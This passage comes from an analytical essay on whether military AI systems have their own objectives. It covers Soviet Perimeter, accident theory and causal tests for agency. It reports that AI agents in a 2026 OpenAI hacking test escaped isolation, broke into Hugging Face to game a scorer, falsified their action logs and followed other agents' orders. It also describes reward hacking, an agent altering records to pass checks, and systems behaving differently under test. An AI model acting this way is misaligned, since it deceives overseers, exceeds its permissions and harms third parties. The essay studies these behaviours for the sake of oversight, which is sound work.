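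Whether Perimeter had autonomy of execution depends on the third step. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated". The team was making a decision only if it could refuse. Otherwise it was part of the mechanism, merely turning a key when a light came on.

The most direct testimony is in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), which collects a Pentagon contractor's interviews with Soviet officials. Four of the interviewees disagree about Perimeter's trigger. The table also includes Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped build the system and later spoke to journalists about it.

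| Witness | Position | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | sensors would trigger the launch and nobody need push a button, but the system is off except in a crisis |
| Vitalii Kataev, 1993 | former Central Committee adviser on strategic arms | leaders would release control to automatic triggers |
| Andriian Danilevich, 1992 | General Staff officer until 1990 | the General Staff rejected the automatic version as too dangerous |
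| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | designer of missile systems | he designed the automatic trigger, but it "was never realized" |
| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | colonel who helped build Perimeter | people in a bunker would have the last word |

Surikov also told Hines and colleagues that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected the trigger on the advice of Korobushin, the same general who had described it to Hines as a working system nine months earlier.

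The command rockets existed, and American intelligence tracked a test in November 1984 in which one of them relayed a launch order to an ordinary missile. The witnesses disagree about whether sensors alone could launch the rockets. According to David Hoffman in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic system but reconsidered and built a semi-automatic one. It left the decision to three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete bunker deep underground. Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that the officers had a checklist of three conditions: the leaders had switched the system on, contact with them was lost, and there had been nuclear explosions.

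This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than the many retellings suggest. No design document is public. The records of Korobushin's and Surikov's interviews are summaries from notes, not transcripts, and they concern events several years earlier. Korobushin had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, so his account is hard to dismiss. However, Kataev sat in on Korobushin's interview six months before giving a similar account, so the two witnesses for an automatic trigger are not fully independent. Surikov's account is credible partly because he reported that his own work was rejected, which an engineer is unlikely to invent. Yarynich had helped build Perimeter, so he had some reason to present it as safe.

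### How the belief in an automatic launch survived

Outside observers could not tell from the 1984 test whether an officer or a sensor had given the order to launch. A radar or satellite would have recorded the same two launches, 40 minutes apart, in either case. Because the observation was equally likely either way, it should not have changed anyone's mind about the trigger, by the same rule for updating odds that showed the flaw in the KGB's blood-donor reports.

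Surikov gave his interview four weeks before Blair's article appeared. His account was not public until 2009, when the National Security Archive published the study as *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. American intelligence could not correct the public story either. In a New York Times report reprinted by The Roanoke Times (1993), some of its analysts called the system unlikely but possible.

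Yarynich corrected Blair within months, in an early 1994 New York Times piece with a headline about the machine's "safety catch". The correction spread much less widely than the story of a doomsday machine. The best-known later account, by Thompson (2009) in Wired, calls the response automatic near the beginning and only later mentions a person in the bunker with the power to launch. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* did report that the machine "wasn't totally automatic". But an excerpt from a book by Imbrie and Buchanan was headlined *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, although every public account of the trigger describes sensors and a few fixed conditions.

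The secrecy looked suspicious because, as the journalist Ron Rosenbaum observed in Slate in 2007, borrowing from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a doomsday machine that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Nicholas Thompson's explanation that the Soviets were secretive by habit, feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and had built it partly to restrain themselves. All three reasons apply equally well to a system with a crew.

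Less is known about Perimeter's current state. Russian Defense Policy reports that Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the rocket forces, has said that it is functioning and has even been improved. He did not explain who or what gives the final order, and Yarynich was not sure of the current design. Testimony about the 1980s therefore does not prove that a crew is still part of the system.

A crew would also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. According to The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, the bunker would have held "relatively junior duty officers" with no communication with the outside world. They could have refused, but they would have had little besides the machine's own indicators to tell a real attack from a false one. Reviewers of target lists were measured earlier by the difference between how often they approve correct and incorrect recommendations. On that measure,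 the officers might have scored close to zero. They could still have hesitated. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, saw his screens report five American missiles and correctly judged the alarm false.

### Harm without intention

An automatic Perimeter could have killed millions of people by mistake, even though it had no desires. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, explains how such disasters happen. The book grew out of his study of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order, with little room to stop or try something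 else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department seldom spreads to the others. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, Perrow expected small faults to combine eventually into a serious accident, even if everyone did their job.

A faulty computer chip set off the American false alarms of June 1980. The air-defence headquarters, NORAD, tested its links to other command centres by constantly sending them messages that gave the number of incoming missiles as zero. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The test messages were a safety measure, but without them the chip would have had no missile counts to alter.

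A second source of data and staff experience with warnings stopped the alarm from going further. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), duty officers had one set of displays with NORAD's analysis and another with direct data from some of the sensors. The direct data showed no attack. Any sign of a threat also set off a conference call between four centres. The most common kind of call took place 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, so the staff had plenty of practice with warnings that turned out not to be attacks.

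The Soviet side had less slack. Korobushin told Hines and colleagues that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites and the missiles took 60 seconds to get ready, then

14:00 − 10:00 − 0:13 − 1:00 = 2:47

He considered this more than enough. Blair (1997) feared that on such a schedule someone would one day launch by mistake, either through a technical failure or in the rush to answer a false warning.

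By this standard Perimeter may have made an accident less likely. Yarynich told Thompson that its purpose was "to avoid a tragic mistake". Leaders who saw an ambiguous signal could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. Explosions at home are also much easier to confirm than launches on another continent.

It also made a new kind of accident possible, in which every component works as designed but the result is a launch nobody intended. An accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow would set off the sensors and cut contact with the city at the same moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that during a crisis there is a one in 1,000 chance that the sensors wrongly indicate an attack and a one in 1,000 chance that contact with Moscow fails for an innocent reason. If the two were independent, they would happen together once in a million crises. If the chance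 of an accidental explosion near Moscow is one in 10,000, the risk of both happening together is at least a hundred times higher.

Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so his theory explains accidents better than it predicts them. It still helps investigators because it offers an ordinary explanation for events that look planned. For example, someone who saw only the screens at Strategic Air Command would have seen what looked like a large, deliberate attack.

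### From secrecy to a machine's own aims

People rarely spell out the reasoning behind the fear that a secret, complex and powerful system may have aims of its own. It seems to go roughly as follows:

1. The system is secret, so outsiders can't see who controls it.
2. It is so complex that even its users can't always explain what it does.
3. Therefore, perhaps nobody controls it.
4. A system that nobody controls follows aims of its own.
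5. It is powerful, so those aims may be catastrophic.

Many systems are secret and complex. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that nobody controls such a system, but they also can't rule out that it is broken, obsolete or nonexistent. Secrecy and complexity would make it likely that nobody is in control only if they were much more common among uncontrolled systems than among controlled ones. They aren't, since armed forces also classify codes, budgets and the range of ordinary missiles.

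Secrecy and complexity are weak evidence that a military system has its own aims. To take invented figures, suppose that one military system in 1,000 has its own aims, that every such system is secret and complex, and that half of the others are too. Learning that a system is secret and complex then raises the chance that it has its own aims from 0.1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

The fourth statement is false. Nobody controls a truck whose brakes have failed, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. The June 1980 alarm spread through a network without anyone directing it, and it had no aim either. To show that a system has aims, one would need evidence of what it does when circumstances change, and secrecy doesn't provide that evidence.

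The power mentioned in the fifth statement affects how much harm a mistake would do, but not how likely the mistake is. A missile system therefore deserves closer inspection than a payroll program, even if both are equally unlikely to go wrong.

### Who has to prove human control

When a weapon is secret, outsiders have to take the government's word that people control it, as they do for the settings of a Patriot battery, and the government holds all the evidence. This is a serious complaint even without any claim about the machine's aims. Reason's *Dr. Strangelaunch* made it in the 1990s about Russia's descriptions of its firing procedures. The burden of proof seems to fall on whoever claims human control.

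This argument is sound, but a government's failure to prove its claim does not show that the machine acts alone. Other countries would have to plan for both possibilities. For Perimeter, that means preparing for an automatic launch while recognising that the best testimony suggests the system does not launch by itself.

DiNapoli argues that officials can nearly always claim a "human in the loop" because they choose where to draw the loop. He gives the example of a driver using cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers the whole journey, but only supervises if it covers just the control of speed. Similarly, even if Perimeter had been fully automatic, the leaders who switched it on would have been in its loop. A 2024 White House framework forbade agencies to use artificial intelligence to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical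 to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify what the human has to do.

A claim of human control can be checked if it states who must act, what they must do, what information they have, and what happens if they do nothing. The last detail is usually the most revealing, because if the rockets would have flown even with the officers in the bunker dead, the launch was automatic.

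Some oversight bodies can examine such claims without making anything public. In the United States, the intelligence and armed services committees of Congress can request classified documents and question officials, though they depend heavily on agencies to tell them what exists. Inspectors general work inside departments and can read internal records and interview staff. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but must then notify Congress. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects how the intelligence agencies use their surveillance powers and has a panel of technical advisers. The Dutch committee that reviews the intelligence services can search their computer systems, so it does not have to rely on what the services hand over.

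With that kind of access and a few good engineers, inspectors could read approval logs, run a model on cases with known answers, and trace whether any output can reach a weapon without a person's decision. They would open the outer of Deeks's two boxes and learn much about how the inner one behaves, though often not why the model gave a particular score. But the British and Dutch bodies oversee intelligence services, so an army's targeting software may be outside their remit. No body inspects one country's launch procedures on behalf of another.

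### What people object to

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The uses differed in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine.

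| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | find enemy supply routes in satellite images | recommend safe evacuation routes | control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | identify potential targets for future air strikes | suggest attack options during combat | detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses and gave the autonomous lethal system the least support. Among the lethal uses, support fell as automation rose, and it fell most where the human step disappeared. The study gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but the correct midpoint is 4. The study presumably used 4 in practice, since it reports Britain's average of 3.89 for the autonomous weapon as the only one below the midpoint. Even the least popular use therefore met with lukewarm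 acceptance in most countries.

People who expected AI to benefit society were much more likely to approve of its military uses. Each extra point on the scale measuring that expectation went with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views on military force. Moral opposition to machines that kill without human control was almost unrelated to support for the six uses combined, but it clearly predicted lower support for the autonomous weapon. The objection seems to be to machines killing on their own, and it doesn't extend to software that advises.

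The tasks in the table differ in more than their degree of automation, which makes them harder to compare. Both "human in the loop" examples are recommendations, so four of the six uses are decision support. Jungherr and colleagues also did not vary secrecy or opacity, so the survey can't show whether people would accept a target list that nobody could explain. Ipsos asked its questions in January 2026, a month before the strike on the school in Minab. At that time, respondents may have been more likely to think of missile bases when asked about "potential targets for future air strikes".

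## What it would mean for a machine to have its own objective

Human approval shows who put a recommendation into effect, but not whose objective it served. The hypothetical supply officer described earlier signed every recommendation, and so carried out the planning program's own aim of keeping stock in the northern depot. An inspector who checked only her signatures would have missed that aim, because finding it requires examining what the program does when circumstances change.

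### Four kinds of objective

People use the word "objective" for at least four things in a computer system. The examples here all concern software that helps an army move supplies.

| Kind | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written objective function | engineers put it in a formula | keep yearly ordering and storage costs low |
| Proxy objective | training rewards a measure that stands in for what people want | get officers to click "accept" |
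| Subgoal | the system adopts it as a step towards an assigned task | find a bridge that can carry tanks |
| Independent machine objective | no responsible person set it or would endorse it | keep stock in the northern depot |

A written objective is the easiest kind to inspect, because an engineer who wants to know why Pilot's Associate gave conflicting advice can read its formulas. A written formula can also be a proxy for the intended goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a boat-racing game that used points as a proxy for racing well. A program learned to collect the same point-earning targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

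Subgoals are usually harmless, and no program could plan a convoy without them. But some are steps that the person who assigned the task would have forbidden, such as altering a record so that a plan passes its checks. Nobody set that outcome or would endorse it, so the definition, read literally, would count every forbidden shortcut as an independent machine objective. It seems better to reserve the term for outcomes that a system would keep pursuing after they stopped helping with its task or raising its score. A forbidden shortcut can do as much damage, but correcting the task may be enough to stop it.

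Training can leave a program with a tendency its designers did not intend. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Training had not favoured collecting the coin over running right, because both had earned the same score. This result does not show whether the program had acquired an objective or only a habit. If the controls had been rewired so that the "right" button moved the figure left, a program with only a habit would have kept pressing that button instead of switching to the one that now moved the figure right.

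### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that talking about what a thing wants is justified when it helps to predict what the thing will do, even if nobody has found a desire inside it. In what he called the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, a chess player can't follow the millions of calculations in a chess program but can safely predict that it will not give away its queen.

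Treating a machine as if it had goals adds little to an engineer's understanding of FRESH, the Pacific Fleet's ship-scheduling program, because the engineer can read the rules. With a large trained network, this may be the only practical way to predict the output. The approach is therefore most useful where people know least about how a machine works, and they can easily forget that it began as a shortcut.

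The stance also has trouble with accidents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops water as well as anything designed to, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

### A test that changes the consequences

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if those actions had different effects.

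They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

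When an experimenter puts cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time, a mouse that wants it goes right. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would have done as well as the real mouse before the change, but badly after it.

In symbols, let π be the policy and M the mechanism that links actions to outcomes. The experimenter sets M to m and then to m′, holds everything else fixed, and lets the system learn about the change. The system may be an agent if, for some such pair,

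P(π | do(M = m)) ≠ P(π | do(M = m′))

The "do" means that the experimenter made the change rather than waiting for it to happen. In words, the system's rule for acting depends on what its actions would bring about. A second condition is that this dependence must disappear when the actions have no effect. Without that condition, a gauge that reads differently in cold weather might pass, even though its readings would be the same if nobody used them.

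A similar experiment separates subgoals from final goals. The mouse adjusts to how slippery the ice is because the ice affects where the mouse ends up. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it stands, and the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, then its position was only a means of getting the cheese.

### Who does the adapting in a fleet scheduler

Suppose a fault at Pearl Harbor reversed FRESH's rankings before they reached the duty officer, so that the least suitable ship went on each mission. FRESH would keep producing the same rankings, because its rules concern radars, fuel and time away from home, and none refers to what happens to the list. The staff would notice that they were sending unsuitable ships, and the engineers would fix the fault, perhaps in a regular update.

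FRESH therefore fails the test on its own but passes when considered together with its staff and engineers. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat connected to a heater that has begun to cool the room. The thermostat makes things worse, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. The objective that adapts to the world belongs to the people, who use the program as one of their tools.

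Machine learning automates some of this adaptation. Wood and colleagues describe a shift in decision support from hand-written rules to training on data, which should let armed forces retrain a system as conditions change. A program with fixed weights is still much like the thermostat, but the program and its retraining process together can respond to the consequences of its advice that the developers measure.

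### A recommender trained on officers' approval

Imagine a program that recommends one of two routes for each supply convoy. Route A is a long mountain road and route B a familiar motorway. A recommendation is right if the convoy would arrive safely and on time. These numbers are invented:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | 90% | 60% |
| Officers accept it | 40% | 80% |

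Arrival reports go to another office, so the developers retrain the program on the only thing they have, which is whether the officer clicked "accept". If p is the share of cases in which the program recommends B, then

acceptance = 0.4(1 − p) + 0.8p = 0.4 + 0.4p

accuracy = 0.9(1 − p) + 0.6p = 0.9 − 0.3p

Acceptance rises with p, so retraining pushes p towards 1. By the end, the acceptance rate has risen from 40 to 80 per cent and accuracy has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent. A manager who sees only the acceptance rate will conclude that the program has improved.

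Officers accept 400 of every 1,000 recommendations of A, and 40 of those are wrong. They accept 800 of every 1,000 recommendations of B, and 320 of those are wrong. (This assumes they are as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a right one.) But more convoys get through with B, 480 compared with 360. Leaving aside what officers do after refusing a recommendation, A is better if the harm from a failed convoy is more than 120/280, or about 43 per cent, of the benefit from a successful one. That could easily be true for an army, but the retraining process has no information about it.

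The causal test shows that this system adapts to changes in officers' approval, but not to changes in whether convoys arrive. If officers came to prefer the mountain road, accepting A 85 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, retraining would switch the program to A. If instead ambushes on the motorway cut B's accuracy to 30 per cent, but the officers who click didn't hear about it, they would still accept B 80 per cent of the time and the program would still recommend it.

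The commander wanted convoys to arrive, but the developers measured good advice by whether officers accepted it. The program now serves to win approval, a purpose nobody chose for it, even though it cannot move lorries itself. Human approval offers little protection here because training rewards the program for getting it. If the program could also choose its wording or which photographs to show, training would favour whatever made officers more likely to approve, including anything that encouraged automation bias. The Israeli military's goal of a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendations and its analysts' judgements could have this effect if engineers trained the software on it, though there is no public sign that they do.

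Acceptance is still a proxy objective. The developers could replace it by collecting the arrival reports and training the program on those. If the program then kept steering officers towards the motorway, against its new training, that would be a reason to suspect it had an objective of its own.

A more elaborate proxy may not help. Some researchers had proposed training a content recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to manipulate real users. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such a model from past users' clicks. If people reacted differently to what they saw, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. An army that trained its program on a simulated officer would have the same problem if it had built the simulation from real officers' clicks.

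### A measure of goal-directedness

The causal test shows whether a system adapts, but not how strongly its behaviour points to a particular goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify this using Dennett's idea. Their measure is how much better an observer could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

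The observer first writes the goal as a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score. The next step is to work out what a system pursuing U would do at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, while assuming nothing else about it. The observer then picks the level that best fits the system's real choices. For a series of decisions with n options each, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/n) ) ]

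Here β is the assumed level of competence, P_β(choice) is the predicted probability, at that level, of the option the system actually took, Σ sums over the decisions, and E averages over the system's behaviour. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, with "maximum entropy" meaning that the predictions are as random as the assumed competence allows.

Suppose a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so

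0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does a mouse that always avoids it. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. The measure reflects how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, so a program that reliably recommended the worst route would score as high as one that reliably recommended the best.

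MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so a program whose advice everybody ignored would score zero for convoy arrivals. They also prove that multiplying the utilities by a constant doesn't change the score. An officer who accepts half of all recommendations, regardless of what they are, therefore leaves the program's score unchanged. The officer halves the program's influence, but the program's choices are just as good evidence of its goal.

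The experiments so far are small. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 40 squares, in which a program had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made more of the program's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it. They warn that the calculation may be impractical for large systems.

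One of their theorems implies that a subgoal is hard to tell from a final objective. If a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later. A program that collects maps to plan a route can therefore look as though maps were its final objective. Telling the two apart takes an experiment, like the one with the free cheese, that breaks the link between them.

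### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the commands the model writes, such as searching a database, running a calculation or sending a message. The program feeds the results back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. If someone asks for a plan to move a brigade, the agent writes a list of steps, such as finding a port and checking its capacity, then works through them.

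Language-model agents are the hardest case for the causal test. A thermostat can't adapt to a rewired heater, and Kenton and colleagues say the same of most trained programs once their weights are fixed. A language-model agent can adapt even with fixed weights, because it can read about the change. If it reads that the port has closed, it looks for another. The people who wrote the task don't have to foresee the closure, so the staff and engineers no longer do all the adapting. But the goal may still be entirely that of the people who wrote the task, since they gave it to the agent as an instruction.

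The Pentagon has announced several plans for such agents. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI to use agents in military planning and wargaming. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The contract that Anthropic signed that July was one of four meant to develop the use of AI agents for national security. The others were with Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 included Agent Network, a project for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to executing attacks. These announcements describe what the Pentagon intends and don't report results. An agent that drafts plans is a decision-support system, but one that helps to execute attacks would be one only if a person still had to approve each effect.

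Planning gives an agent many opportunities to pursue forbidden subgoals. In the transport plan described earlier, the port could unload 4,000 tonnes a day but needed to handle 6,000. An agent told to make the plan pass its feasibility check could propose a second port. If it had access to the port's records, it could also make the plan pass by changing the recorded capacity from 4,000 to 6,000.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

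In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did something similar on a much larger scale. The test measured each agent's hacking skill by giving it a piece of software to break into in a specified way. The agents were supposed to work alone, mostly without internet access. Some of their tasks were impossible. Many agents found ways to communicate and get online, and a large group then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

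OpenAI published its account on 26 August. On the same day METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released a separate investigation with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

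Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the attack as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but within hours the agents had a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. The scorer OpenAI was using made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing.

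Most of this is consistent with agents pursuing a proxy objective through forbidden subgoals. The assigned task was to break into a particular program, the proxy was a passing score, and access to Hugging Face was a way to get that score. OpenAI's figures support this reading. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. If the agents had an independent objective of breaking into companies, they would have had no reason to focus their discussions so heavily on the hardest tasks.

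OpenAI's account of the training is consistent with this. Attempts to cheat by searching for hidden files and probing the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the attack. It also found that agents given the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test.

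Certain agents, however, stopped working on their own tasks to collect things that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. OpenAI lists adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns behind the incident. In one case, an agent objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent sent it a "GO" and a six-minute deadline. No responsible person had given that order. If a headquarters' planning agents took instructions from one another in this way, it could not rely on its chain of command.

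Even so, helping the group may also have been a subgoal. The group was mostly looking for a general method of cheating, which would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Wijk and colleagues note that some of the volunteers assumed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little left to lose. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

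The incident therefore shows agents going far beyond their instructions to pursue a score that people had set. This is dangerous, though it falls short of an independent machine objective. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. An agent can rate very high on that scale while pursuing only its assigned task. Researchers could test whether the attack had become an end in itself by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the network and convincing the agents that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents then submitted their answers and stopped, getting information about the scorer had been a subgoal. If they kept trying to break into other systems, the task would be much less able to explain their behaviour.

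Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give an earlier starting date of 26 June, but nearly every record they read dated from 7 July or later. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The earlier training was outside the investigation's scope, although The Decoder reports that METR had wanted such investigations to examine how an agent's "motives" arose from its training.

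### Whether behaviour can reveal an objective

The title of *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sums up a common objection to all these tests, which is that any behaviour is consistent with many goals. A program that sends stock north might aim to fill the northern depot, empty the southern one or make work easier for northern lorry drivers. At the extreme, one can say that any machine's goal is to do exactly what it does, and no observation could contradict this.

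MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge limits to their measure of goal-directedness. Any system without randomness gets the highest possible score if the goal being tested is to take the actions it already takes, so it would be pointless to measure a language model against the text it produces. The score may also be misleadingly low if a system pursues a goal that nobody thought to measure. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own test, in which a step towards the true goal can look like the goal itself if the true goal is left out.

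An audit trail is weaker evidence if the system under inspection can edit it. The agents in the July incident researched ways to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though all were on a small scale.

The best reply is that experiments can separate explanations that fit past behaviour equally well. Go back to the depot program and suppose there are two theories about it. One holds that it has a faulty formula for losses on the southern road, the other that it has acquired the aim of keeping stock in the north. Testers repair the road in a simulator. With invented numbers, a program with the faulty formula should now send stock north in 30 per cent of cases, while one with the northern aim will find some other reason and do so in 80 per cent.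 In ten trials, it sends stock north eight times. By the rule for updating odds given earlier, the result multiplies the odds of the second theory by

(0.8/0.3)⁸ × (0.2/0.7)² ≈ 209

If the testers initially put the chance of a northern aim at one in 1,000, they should now put it at about 17 per cent. Another ten trials with the same result would raise it to about 98 per cent. These figures assume that the trials are independent and that no third theory explains the results. A second faulty formula, for spoilage in the south, would predict the same results, so the testers would also have to vary the spoilage. They can never exclude every alternative, but a court can't either when it infers a defendant's intention from his actions.

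A program that could recognise the simulator might still behave differently in a war. Researchers might eventually solve this by looking for aims inside the network, because what they found there would not depend on how the program behaved in a test. MacDermott and colleagues think this approach could have advantages over theirs but say the research is still in its infancy. For now, their measure requires running different policies in the system's environment, and they say it can't be calculated from observations alone. An oversight body would therefore need a working copy of the software and a realistic simulator as well as the approval logs.
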